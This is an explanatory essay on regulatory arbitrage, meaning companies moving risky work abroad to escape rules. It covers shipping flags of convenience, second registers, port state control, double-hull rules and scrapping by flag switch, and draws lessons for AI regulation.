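# Moving Risky Research and Production Abroad to Escape Regulation: Precedents and Lessons for AI

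## What does it mean to move risky work abroad to escape a rule?

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a weaker rule applies to it. A company or laboratory that faces a strict rule at home can sometimes do this by moving the work to a country with a weaker one, or by registering it there. Shipowners, drug companies testing new medicines, stem cell scientists, virologists, Bitcoin miners and makers of hazardous goods have all done this or been accused of it. Governments writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now worry about the same thing, since a developer could in principle train a model in one country and sell access to it in another.

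The home country is the one whose rule someone is avoiding. The host country is the one that receives the work.

Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the term "regulatory arbitrage" to discussions of offshore finance in the deregulation era and finds little agreement on what it covers. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, distinguishes categorical arbitrage, which changes the legal label on an activity (Uber treating its drivers as something other than employees), from jurisdictional arbitrage, which changes whose law applies. Jurisdictional arbitrage does not always require moving physical operations. Before the European Union's strict privacy law took effect, for example, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users.

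Companies also move work abroad for lower wages, faster construction, better engineers or cheaper electricity. Pollman quotes the legal scholar Annelise Riles, who defines arbitrage as the case where "all relevant differences are differences of law or regulatory practice." By this test, if a company would still move when the two countries had identical rules, the move is ordinary business. Real decisions usually mix motives, and speed is especially hard to classify. A plant may open sooner abroad because the host country requires no safety review, which is arbitrage, or because builders are available, which is not.

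### Five hooks

Whether moving an activity abroad escapes a rule depends on the fact, or "hook", that brought the activity under the home country's law. *The new EU “extraterritoriality”*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, lists conduct, nationality and presence as the established triggers for EU law, and describes newer ones that cover conduct abroad. Five hooks are enough to analyze relocation, and a single invented example can illustrate them all.

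Suppose a company makes an industrial solvent. The process gives off fumes that harm workers and neighbours, and a toxic residue stays in the finished product. The company's home country passes a law requiring manufacturers to use sealed reactors, which contain the fumes, and to keep the residue below a limit. The company considers a site in a host country that has neither requirement.

If a law is purely territorial, it applies only to activity inside the country. A company that closes its plant at home and opens one abroad therefore leaves the home inspectors with nothing to inspect.

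A market-access hook applies when a product enters the country, wherever the company made it. The home government bans the sale of any solvent above the residue limit, and customs officers can test a drum to check. It could also refuse solvent made in unsealed reactors, but testing a drum wouldn't show which kind of reactor was used, so officials would have to visit the foreign plant or trust a certificate. Such conditions are formally territorial because they take effect at the border. *Whither Territoriality* (2014) argues that the EU nominally relies on territory when it sets conditions for foreign goods and services, but in practice sets norms well beyond its borders.

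A law with a nationality hook binds the country's own citizens and companies wherever they act. The solvent maker would break such a law by running unsealed reactors abroad, but a locally owned competitor next door would not. The law is also harder to enforce because the evidence is in a foreign country, and the company may be able to escape it by selling the plant or registering elsewhere.

A funding hook attaches conditions to public money. If the company develops its solvent with a government grant, the government can require sealed reactors at every site, including foreign ones, as a condition of the grant. The condition does not bind a company that takes no grant.

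A supplier hook lets a government control an activity by restricting something it needs, such as insurance, finance or chips. Say the process depends on a catalyst that only two firms make, both in the home country. The government can forbid them to supply any plant with unsealed reactors, without having to deal with the plant itself. *When Code Isn't Law* (Wu, 2003) describes the same logic in copyright, using the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman's term "gatekeeper". Copyright holders long enforced their rights against the few businesses able to distribute works on a mass scale. File-sharing programs cut out those businesses and left only a multitude of individual users to pursue. A supplier hook likewise lasts only as long as the input comes from a few suppliers within the government's reach.

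### When leaving pays

A company deciding whether to go can compare what it saves with what it loses. Relocation pays when:

compliance cost saved > moving costs + lost market access + expected penalties

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. The inequality closely resembles one that Wu uses for lawbreaking in general. People invest in getting around a law when the benefit exceeds the cost of the method plus whatever punishment they still expect. His example is a driver who gains $50 from speeding and faces a 20% chance of a $500 fine. The expected fine is $100, so the driver obeys. If a $40 radar detector removes all risk of a fine, the driver comes out $10 ahead by speeding, and the same $500 fine no longer works as a deterrent.

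Suppose sealed reactors and residue control would cost the solvent maker $10 million a year. Building abroad, shipping the product back and replacing lost staff would cost $3 million a year, spread over the life of the plant. If the law has only a territorial hook, the company saves $7 million a year by leaving. Each of the other hooks changes part of this calculation, as these invented figures show (in millions of dollars a year).

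| Hook | What the home country adds | Cost saved | Moving costs | Lost market access | Expected penalties | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Nothing beyond the rule for plants at home | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Market-access | Closes a market worth 12 in profit to non-compliant solvent | 10 | 3 | 12 | 0 | −5 |
| Nationality | Fines of 40, with a 20% chance of paying each year | 10 | 3 | 0 | 8 | −1 |
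| Funding | Withdraws a grant of 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Supplier | Cuts off the catalyst; a substitute costs 8 more | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The lost grant counts as a penalty because it works like a fine the company is certain to pay. In this example, it is too small to stop the company from moving abroad.

These results are sensitive to their assumptions. If investigators working in a foreign country have a 5% chance of successfully imposing a fine, rather than 20%, the expected penalty under the nationality hook drops to $2 million and moving becomes profitable again. The market-access figure assumes that the company must comply for all of its output or none, but it may be able to comply for the 60% it sells at home and skip the precautions for the rest. If the cost of precautions is proportional to output, this saves $4 million. After paying $3 million to move, the company comes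 out $1 million ahead and keeps its market. Buyers at home get compliant solvent, but the work has still moved abroad. The saving disappears altogether only if a single production process has to serve every market.

Some drawbacks of moving are harder to measure in money. Pollman points out that a company usually cannot choose one of a country's laws without also taking on its workforce, investors and other rules. She also describes the loss of "social license", meaning public tolerance of how a business behaves. London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in 2017, partly over a software tool that Uber had used elsewhere to evade law enforcement. Uber won a short licence on appeal the next year, after agreeing to new oversight. Such drawbacks help explain why companies exploit the differences between countries' laws less than they could.

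### Displacement and erosion

Displacement occurs when people do work abroad that they would have done at home if not for a rule there. Erosion occurs when the home rule weakens because people moved work abroad or threatened to. The government may repeal or relax the rule, or so little work may remain at home that the rule covers almost nothing.

Either can occur alone. Half the solvent industry might leave while the law stays as strict for the half that remains. Or the legislature might drop the sealed-reactor requirement in response to a credible threat to leave, before any company has moved.

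To show displacement, a researcher needs a comparison group of similar activity that the rule does not cover. Counting foreign plants cannot separate the rule's effect from other causes. Suppose home production of the solvent falls by 30% in the three years after the law, while production abroad rises. If home production of a similar chemical outside the law falls by 20% over the same years because energy prices went up, then the law accounts for roughly ten points of the solvent's fall.

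The evidence for erosion is a documented change in the home rule, with relocation among the stated reasons. This evidence is imperfect because companies that want a looser rule have an incentive to exaggerate their readiness to leave, and ministers may cite the threat to justify a change they already wanted. A stated reason is more credible when measured displacement supports it. If the rule remains in force, the test is how much of the activity it still covers.

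### Do rules race down or get pulled up?

The best-known prediction about mobile industries is the race to the bottom. One country loosens its rules to attract business. Others lose investment and loosen theirs in response, and this repeats until all of them have weaker protection than they would have chosen together. Its defenders include Peter Swire, who argues in his writing on American environmental law that competition among the states would produce significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum standards.

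The rival expectation is that large markets pull standards upward. Manufacturers that want to sell in California must meet its strict rules, and many find it cheaper to build everything to that standard than to run separate lines. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's version the Brussels effect. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) argues that the effect requires a jurisdiction with a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. The jurisdiction must also regulate something that cannot leave, such as consumers, rather than capital. And companies must find it impractical to keep different standards for different markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

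Non-divisibility can be economic, legal or technical. Dow Chemical, for economic reasons, announced that it would bring all its production into line with the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever the products were sold. The EU's decision to block General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell stopped the merger everywhere, even though the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot legally merge in one country and stay separate in another. Google could not easily isolate its European data for technical reasons, so it adjusted its practices everywhere. When the conditions are not met, foreign companies have little reason to adapt to EU rules. An EU directive on scrapping old vehicles changed little for American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers adapted to it.

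There is little evidence to support the simple race. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. A race requires both displacement and erosion: firms must move in response to differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules with those moves in mind. They found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. More often, domestic politics leaves countries with different rules. Where rules do converge, it is usually because countries deliberately agree on them or copy each other.

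Some studies support the upward pull more strongly than others. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports a pattern consistent with it in developing countries that export cars and car parts to places with stricter emission standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at total spending on pollution control across American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played a minor role at best. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. A car must meet an exhaust standard to be sold, but much pollution-control spending concerns how a factory runs, which distant buyers have little reason to check.

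On this view, the two theories conflict less than their names suggest, because the race to the bottom concerns where companies put their work and the upward pull mostly concerns what they sell. An industry could face both at once, like the solvent maker that moves abroad but still meets the residue limit for its customers at home. For AI, Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments and companies to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, and thinks clubs of like-minded countries could result.

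### Leaving a law or changing it

Relocation is only one response to an unwelcome rule. Wu divides such responses into avoidance and change. Avoidance lowers the chance of punishment without changing the law, either by hiding a violation or by reshaping conduct so that the law no longer covers it. Change means lobbying or litigating to alter the law. For example, when the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in the early 1990s to regulate dietary supplements like drugs, the industry lobbied Congress, which soon limited the agency's authority.

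Wu distinguishes changing a law from avoiding it by who benefits. Repealing a law helps everyone it used to bind, including those who contributed nothing to the campaign. If repealing the speed limit costs $100,000, no driver who gains $50 will pay for it alone, though 100,000 drivers could do it for a dollar each. A radar detector, by contrast, benefits only its owner. Wu therefore expects well-organised groups to seek change and scattered ones to settle for avoidance. Yew and Judge (2025) apply the distinction to AI companies in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They treat some uses of encryption and synthetic data as avoidance, and the promotion of voluntary safety evaluations as an attempt at change.

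A company that moves abroad avoids a rule, but it can also threaten to move as a way to get the rule changed. The threat probably works better for a large employer than for a small laboratory whose departure would matter little. A company has less leverage once it has left, so if many companies leave, the home rule could even become safer because fewer opponents remain in the country to lobby against it.

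### Where the harm arises

Moving the plant abroad relocates only one of the solvent's two harms. Residue in the drums endangers buyers at home wherever the plant stands, so the home government has a reason to act and can do so at the border. The fumes harm whoever lives near the plant, so moving it shifts that harm to people who have no vote in the country that wrote the law. Testing the drums at the border may not reveal a leak at the plant, because a drum from a leaking reactor may be chemically identical to one from a sealed reactor.

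Earlier scholars largely left rules about production methods out of the California effect. Bradford argues that a large market's influence extends further than they thought, but she accepts that a company can easily follow European labour rules for its staff in Europe and looser ones elsewhere. Some harms also begin at a plant abroad and cross back over the border, for instance down a river. The home country then still faces the danger but has lost the right to inspect its source. A government therefore needs to know early on whether the harm from an activity that might leave travels with the product or arises where the work is done.

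## How did flags of convenience let shipowners choose their regulator?

A shipowner can change the law that governs a ship by registering it in another country. The ship can stay in the same trade and the owner can keep the same office, so moving costs are close to zero. This makes shipping a useful first case. The industry calls national registers that accept foreign-owned ships "open registers", while critics, above all the seafarers' unions, call them "flags of convenience".

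### How a ship gets a nationality

The owner, often a company that exists only to hold the one ship, applies to a country's register and proves that it owns the ship. Surveyors check the vessel. The register then records the ship's name, size and owner and issues a certificate. The ship now flies the country's flag and has its nationality, and the country becomes its "flag state". *The Impact of the Flag of Convenience Regime into Shipping Industry* (Pham, 2024) reports that some open registers do all this online and promise to finish within a day.

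No country governs the high seas, so the law of the sea keeps order there by placing each ship under one state, the one whose flag it flies. *A Critical Analysis of Flag State Duties* (Hosanee, 2009) cites a 1948 British ruling that a ship without a flag has no right to freedom of navigation, and an American court that called such ships "international pariahs". The flag state's law can prevail even in another country's harbour. In *Lauritzen v. Larsen* (1953), a Danish sailor who had joined a Danish ship in New York sued under American law after he was injured in Havana. The US Supreme Court applied Danish law, largely because the ship flew the Danish flag.

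A flag state's power over its ships is thus a nationality hook, but the owner picks the nationality.

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lets every state set its own conditions for registering ships, but adds that "there must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship". Article 92 limits a ship to one flag at a time and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register of ships, apply its law to their masters and crews, make sure that the ships are seaworthy and properly crewed, and hold inquiries into serious accidents.

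The Convention never defines "genuine link", though the phrase suggests a test of ownership. *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) traces the idea to the 1890s, when a body of international lawyers proposed that a ship's owners should share its nationality. States ignored the proposal. In 1956 the UN's law commission suggested making a genuine link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality. Two years later, diplomats kept the phrase but dropped the condition on recognition.

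That omission decided a case in 1999. Guinea had arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's flag because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea disagreed. It held that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and gives other states no grounds to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor supervision can report it to the flag state, which must investigate. A 1986 UN treaty would have required flag states to have a stake in either the ownership or the crewing of their ships, but it needed 40 countries with a quarter of world tonnage to join and has never come into force.

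Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks an ownership test would have been a mistake, because a small state can supervise a foreign-owned fleet through a few offices in shipping hubs, the power to strike a bad ship off the register, and classification societies, which are private bodies that survey ships. Hosanee still wants a visible link between flag, ship and owner. Classification societies also have a weakness, since the owner pays for the survey and can switch to another society.

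### From Prohibition to Liberia

American shipowners began registering ships in Panama in the early 1920s. The Seamen's Act of 1915 had regulated sailors' hours, pay and food, set lifeboat standards, and required officers and crew to share a language. Owners who used Panama's flag escaped these rules, and Pham reports that they paid crews on the Japanese wage scale, far below Western rates.

Panama's register also attracted shipowners who wanted to avoid Prohibition. Its first foreign ship, the *Belen Quezada*, smuggled liquor between Canada and the United States. In 1922 United American Lines moved two liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, to Panama after the US attorney general ruled that Prohibition applied aboard American ships everywhere. The Supreme Court rejected his reading the next year in *Cunard v. Mellon*. It held that Prohibition did not apply to American ships on the high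 seas but did apply to foreign ships in American waters. Under that ruling, changing flags did not exempt the liners from any restriction on alcohol that they would have faced as American ships.

Liberia opened its register in the late 1940s with help from Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, and by 1968 it had overtaken Britain's as the largest in the world. A US-based company still administers it.

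Open registers held about 4% of the world fleet in the 1950s and more than 30% by the mid-1980s, according to Gianni's *Real and Present Danger*, a 2008 report for the conservation group WWF and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF). By a broader measure, which counts all tonnage under a flag other than the owner's, the share rose from 41.5% in 1989 to 66% in 2007. It had reached 70% by January 2025, according to *Review of maritime transport 2025*, published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The figures are in deadweight tons, the weight a ship can carry. Foreign flags cover a smaller share of ships by number, about 53%, because many small vessels fly national flags.

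| Country of ownership | Fleet (million deadweight tons) | Share under a foreign flag |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 398 | 88% |
| China | 347 | 61% |
| Japan | 241 | 84% |
| Germany | 72 | 89% |
| Norway | 52 | 68% |
| United States | 46 | 77% |
| Denmark | 42 | 50% |

The ten largest open registers hold 55% of world tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Not all of that tonnage moved abroad to escape regulation. A Chinese owner who registers in Hong Kong counts as using a foreign flag, and some owners choose a flag because their bank prefers it. Nobody knows how many of these ships would have stayed at home under looser rules. But the scale of the shift is hard to explain by wages, builders or customers, because a new flag changes little about a ship except its legal position.

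At the start of 2026, Liberia's fleet totaled 447 million deadweight tons, Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Panama's fleet, measured in gross tons (a unit of volume), then shrank by 15% between January and September, and the Marshall Islands moved into second place, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026). Panama had stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. Chinese authorities had also begun to inspect Panamanian ships more closely after a dispute over ports on the canal, and some Chinese leasing companies refused to finance new vessels unless the owners changed flag.

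Host countries earn little from each ship. One estimate in the same report puts Liberia's maritime revenue for 2026 at about $30 million, or less than ten cents per gross ton on its register. The total still matters to a small national budget. Shipowners can switch to one of many rival registers by filing a form, so a register that charged much more or imposed costly rules on its own would risk losing customers.

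### What owners gained

Open registers typically charge a fee based on the ship's size and don't tax its profits from international trade. They also let owners hire crews from anywhere, whereas traditional registers usually reserve some or all posts for citizens of the flag country.

Shipowners saved the most on crews. Pham compares median pay of $35,810 a year for American seamen in 2009 with $2,000 to $3,000 for Filipino and Chinese able seamen in 2006. An American chief engineer earned $63,630 and a Filipino one about $5,500. These comparisons probably overstate the gap, because the International Labour Organization then recommended a minimum of about $500 a month for able seamen, excluding overtime, and many Filipinos on international ships earned at least that. Even so, an owner could cut the wage bill by well over half. The American line Sea-Land had 28 of its 63 ships under foreign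 flags in 1999 and saved up to $3.5 million a year on each of the 28.

Some owners also wanted lighter inspection or secrecy. A chain of shell companies in several countries can hide who owns a ship and therefore who should pay if it sinks. *National and EU role in flag competitiveness*, a study of Greek shipping by Paraskevas, adds quicker paperwork and the avoidance of particular regulations to the usual motives. Owners rarely say which motive decided their choice of flag.

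### Second registers and erosion at home

In the late 1980s several European governments concluded that they could not keep ships under their ordinary rules. Norway opened a second register in 1987, Denmark in 1988 and West Germany in 1989. Ships on these registers flew the national flag but could employ foreign sailors at wages closer to those in the sailors' own countries.

The fleet under Norway's flag shrank from roughly 28 million gross tons in 1977 to roughly 6 million in 1987. The government wanted to stop shipowners from leaving and to preserve jobs for Norwegian officers and in the onshore businesses that served the fleet. The Norwegian International Ship Register let owners negotiate pay with foreign unions, but it generally required a Norwegian captain and barred the ships from carrying cargo between Norwegian ports. Within about three years the fleet was back above 20 million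 gross tons, though some of this growth came from new purchases and from foreign owners, whom the register also admitted, rather than from returning ships.

Denmark acted before losing nearly as much of its fleet, which had stayed at around five million gross tons. Its new register allowed local wages for foreign crew and exempted seafarers from income tax, so owners could offer lower gross pay. West Germany's fleet had fallen from nearly 10 million gross tons in the late 1970s to about 4 million, and it barely recovered in the first years of that country's own new register.

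Unions fought the German law in court. When the shipping company Sloman Neptun tried to hire Filipino sailors on the new terms, its works council refused consent. The dispute reached the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 1993 that the law did not give shipowners an illegal subsidy, because the saving came from lower wages and involved no transfer of state resources. Two years later Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law and struck down one provision on collective agreements. It accepted that lawmakers could offer foreign sailors weaker protection on German ships, since shipowners might otherwise switch to foreign flags and German law would no longer protect the crews at all.

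Denmark faced a different complaint. Under its law, Danish unions' agreements for crews on the second register can cover only sailors who, broadly speaking, live in Denmark. The ILO's supervisory bodies have repeatedly objected that this restricts collective bargaining.

These registers are clear cases of erosion. Ships had left, governments gave their departure as the reason for the change, and the new laws removed the rules that made national crews expensive. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that businesses leaving and governments loosening rules in response, the two halves of a race to the bottom, seldom occur together, but both happened with seafarers' pay. Norway and Denmark did keep their safety standards. In January 2026 Denmark was one of only ten flags with positive marks on every criterion used by the shipowners' association, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Denmark Maintains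 Top Position Among the World’s Best-Performing Flag States* (2026).

The concessions brought back only part of the fleet. Danish owners now keep half their tonnage registered at home, Norwegian owners about a third and German owners 11%. Several European countries later replaced the ordinary profits tax on shipping with a small charge based on tonnage, much like the open registers' fees. Paraskevas notes that ships kept leaving even where national registers had matched such terms.

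### Did standards fall or converge?

The unions blame open registers for a general decline in safety and working conditions. Gianni describes how investigators could not trace the owner of the *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker that sank off France in 1999. The owner eventually came forward, and Malta bore none of the responsibility. In 2000 a Cambodian official said of his country's register, "We don't know or care who owns the ships." Two years later French forces seized a Cambodian-flagged ship for smuggling cocaine, and Cambodia closed the register to foreigners.

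Shipowners answer that a register's type is a poor guide to its quality. Their association, the International Chamber of Shipping, publishes a yearly table that scores flags on 19 criteria, including their inspection records and the treaties they have ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama) each had at most one negative mark in the latest edition. In 2009, by contrast, the Bahamas, Malta and Panama were each on at least one port authority's list of flags for extra attention.

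The International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025/2026* (2026) is weaker evidence than it looks. It warns that ratifying a treaty does not prove enforcement, and its criterion for average fleet age automatically gives 90% of flags a positive mark. The association also represents the owners who benefit from open registers. The unions have interests too, since many of their members lost jobs to lower-paid crews.

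In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre offers an account that fits both sides' evidence. She argues that competition produced a race to the middle. New registers use low standards to attract ships, then raise those standards when ports, unions or other states begin to deny their ships access to something valuable. Meanwhile, traditional maritime countries relax some of their own rules to keep their fleets. On her account, open registers improved because outsiders penalized low standards, so the improvement might not last if that pressure eased.

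Tony Alderton and Nik Winchester of Cardiff University objected to treating open registers as a single group. They found wide differences between registers in two 2002 papers, *Globalisation and de-regulation in the maritime industry* and *Flag states and safety*. Established registers had working administrations and reputations to protect, while newcomers were more likely to compete by applying little scrutiny. This helps explain how the problem could persist even as the largest open registers improved. When one flag rejects substandard ships, their owners can look for another, and some small registers have recently grown fast by taking old tankers that carry sanctioned oil.

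Panama, a large register, recently gave up business to protect its reputation by banning older tankers and bulk carriers. Its fleet then shrank, but its dispute with China happened at the same time, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the decline was due to the stricter policy.

Pay has followed a different course from safety. The ITF's 2008 list of flags of convenience included the second registers of Germany and France, although the ITF defines such flags by foreign ownership. The federation also considers how well a flag state enforces social standards for crews. A 2006 labour convention now sets minimum conditions for seafarers worldwide, and most countries with large open registers have joined it. But it does not require a German owner to pay a Filipino engineer a German wage, and since 1989 German law has not required this on ships in the second register.

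## Have port inspections and market-access rules brought ships back under control?

A tanker registered in Liberia still has to unload its oil where people want to buy it. While it is in port, it is inside another country's territory, and officials there can inspect it, detain it or ban it from returning. An owner can easily register a ship in a different country but has little say over where the customers are, so port rules are harder to escape than the rules of the country where the ship is registered.

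### Inspections in port

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker owned by an American oil company, lost its steering and broke up off Brittany, spilling more than 220,000 tonnes of crude. Several North Sea countries had just agreed to check working conditions on visiting ships, and after the wreck European governments wanted checks on safety and pollution too. In January 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. The resulting organisation, the Paris MoU, now has 28 members, including Canada, though it suspended Russia in 2022.

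Inspectors enforce international treaties on ship safety, pollution and crews' working conditions. Owners could otherwise avoid these rules by registering their ships in countries that have not joined the treaties, so the treaties require port states to give those ships "no more favourable treatment" than others.

Authorities choose which ships to inspect based on risk. Each ship gets a profile based on its age, type and inspection history, and on the records of its flag, managing company and classification society. High-risk ships are due for inspection every five or six months, and low-risk ships only every two or three years. According to ABS, an American classification society, the inspector starts by checking the certificates and looking around the ship, and examines it in detail if something seems wrong.

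If the defects are serious, the inspector detains the ship until the owner repairs them, and a detained ship earns nothing. Members can also ban a ship from all their ports. They issued 45 bans between 2023 and 2025, 33 of them after repeated detentions and 11 because the ship did not go to the agreed repair yard.

Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships in 688 of them, or 4.18%, according to *Port State Control* (2026). The rate was 4.03% in 2024 and about 3% in 2019. Bans rose from 15 to 19 over the last year. The Paris MoU looked for a type of defect that might explain the rise in detentions but found none. Inspectors deliberately select risky ships, so the detention rate describes the ships they inspected better than it describes the world fleet.

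Detention rates in other regions have moved in different directions. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* records 35,546 inspections, the most in the MOU's history, and a falling detention rate. The Black Sea rate rose to 6.78%, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*, but the war in Ukraine has disrupted shipping there.

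### Ranking the flags

The Paris MoU also grades flag states on three years of inspections. It treats a 7% detention rate as the yardstick and allows for chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

and on the White List if they fall below

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93).

Flags in between are grey. The square root term makes the margin proportionally wider for small fleets, so a few unlucky inspections will not put them on the Black List. Panama had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025, and 7% of that is 401. The margin is about 32 either way, so Panama needed fewer than 369 detentions to make the White List, and it had 338.

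| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

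Making the White List is a modest achievement, since a flag can do worse than average and still qualify, as Panama and Liberia did. But the big open registers do far better than the worst flags, which fits Alderton and Winchester's objection to treating open registers as one group. The ten blacklisted flags accounted for about 5% of inspections over the three years but a fifth of detentions.

The grades matter to shipowners because a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the White List and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. A register that admits too many bad ships therefore exposes its good ones to more frequent inspections and delays. DeSombre credits this kind of outside pressure with raising open registers' standards to a middle level.

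### Do inspections prevent accidents?

Detentions show that inspectors find defects. To learn whether ships become safer as a result, Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections from several regional regimes with more than 11,000 casualties (the industry's word for accidents) over six years. They used binary logistic regression, which in its simplest form estimates

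ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × inspection + c × ship characteristics

where p is the probability that a ship has an accident. A negative b means that inspected ships have lower odds of an accident than uninspected ships with the same characteristics.

Researchers could measure an effect on very serious casualties (those involving deaths, severe pollution or the total loss of a ship), but not on lesser accidents.

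Such a study is difficult mainly because inspectors don't choose ships at random. They look for bad ships, which are more likely to have accidents anyway, so a simple comparison could make inspections look useless or even harmful. It can also make inspections look more effective than they are, because owners who trade regularly with strict ports may take better care of their ships. A second study, *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2008), paired similar ships to filter out differences in flag, age, type and ownership. It also separated official inspections from "vetting", the private checks that oil companies make before hiring a tanker. Pairing removes only recorded differences, and the quality of a ship's management is hard to record.

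Later research casts doubt on how authorities choose which ships to inspect. TradeWinds reports that more than 70% of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had no port inspection that year, though the figure is hard to interpret without the share of all ships that went uninspected. Knapp told TradeWinds that the regimes rely too much on flags and past detentions, and the research suggests that better prediction could nearly halve the number of risky ships they miss. In data for 2018, a ship's estimated chance of detention had almost no correlation with its estimated chance of a serious incident (−0.04), so a falling detention rate would be weak evidence that serious incidents were falling too.

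### Double hulls

Port inspectors mostly enforce standards that governments have already agreed on. The United States went further after the American-flagged *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. In the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, Congress required double hulls on every tanker entering American waters, rather than on American ships alone. Foreign tankers carried much of the country's imported oil. A double hull has two layers with a gap between them, so that a minor grounding or collision does not open the cargo tanks.

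Double hulls suit market-access rules well because an inspector can see whether a ship has one, and the owner cannot leave it behind on voyages to other countries. In Bradford's terms, the standard is non-divisible for each ship but divisible for a fleet, because an owner could send double-hulled tankers to Texas and keep old single-hulled ones working elsewhere.

The IMO followed in 1992 with a slower worldwide rule. Two old single-hulled tankers then caused bad spills in Europe. The *Erika* sank in December 1999, and the *Prestige*, registered in the Bahamas, broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. After each wreck, the EU moved to bring the deadlines forward, and the IMO changed its rule soon afterwards.

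| Rule | New tankers | Existing single-hulled tankers |
|---|---|---|
| US Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Double hull if ordered after June 1990 | Out by age and size from 1995 to 2010; until 2015 for those with a double bottom or double sides |
| IMO, 1992 | Double hull or equivalent if ordered from July 1993 | Generally out at 25 or 30 years old |
| IMO, 2001, after the *Erika* | Unchanged | Out by 2015 at the latest |
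| EU, 2003, after the *Prestige* | Unchanged | Oldest types out by 2005, the rest by 2010; none carrying heavy oil to EU ports from October 2003 |
| IMO, December 2003 | Unchanged | Much the same dates as the EU, but flag states could allow some ships to trade until 2015 |

The last row left a loophole for lenient flag states. The IMO's rule closed much of it by letting port states turn away ships operating on such an extension.

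Tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes averaged about 25 a year in the 1970s, nine in the 1980s, eight in the 1990s, three in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Double hulls can explain only part of this decline, because few tankers had them before the 1990s and about two-thirds of the decline had happened by then. Over the same decades, navigation improved, traffic lanes separated ships in busy straits, port inspections spread, and oil companies vetted the ships they hired more carefully. Market-access rules succeeded more clearly in changing the fleet itself, since tanker owners everywhere ended up building to a design standard set by two large markets.

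### Changing flags before the scrapyard

The EU's scrapping rule, which depends on a ship's flag, has worked much less well. Old ships contain asbestos, heavy metals and leftover oil. Yards in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan break up most of the world's scrapped tonnage, usually by running ships onto a beach and cutting them apart, often without heavy machinery. Campaigners have counted 449 deaths in South Asian yards since 2009.

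Since the end of 2018, the EU Ship Recycling Regulation has required owners of large EU-flagged ships to scrap them at a yard on an approved list. At the end of 2023 the list had 45 yards, none of them in South Asia. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1257/2013* (2025) found that in 2023 South Asian yards paid more than €500 per tonne of a ship's empty weight, while Turkish yards paid €280 to €340 and EU yards €84 to €102. For an average ship, an owner can get over €1.5 million more from a South Asian yard than from a European one.

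An owner typically collects it by selling the ship to a "cash buyer", a trader in old ships. These traders handle about 80% of sales for scrap. The buyer registers the ship in a country such as Palau, Comoros or Saint Kitts and Nevis, sometimes changes its name, and sends it to the beach for scrapping. Cash buyers often don't disclose their plans for the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Says Owners “Significantly Undermining” Recycling Regs by Flag Switches*, so the seller can say it expected the ship to keep trading.

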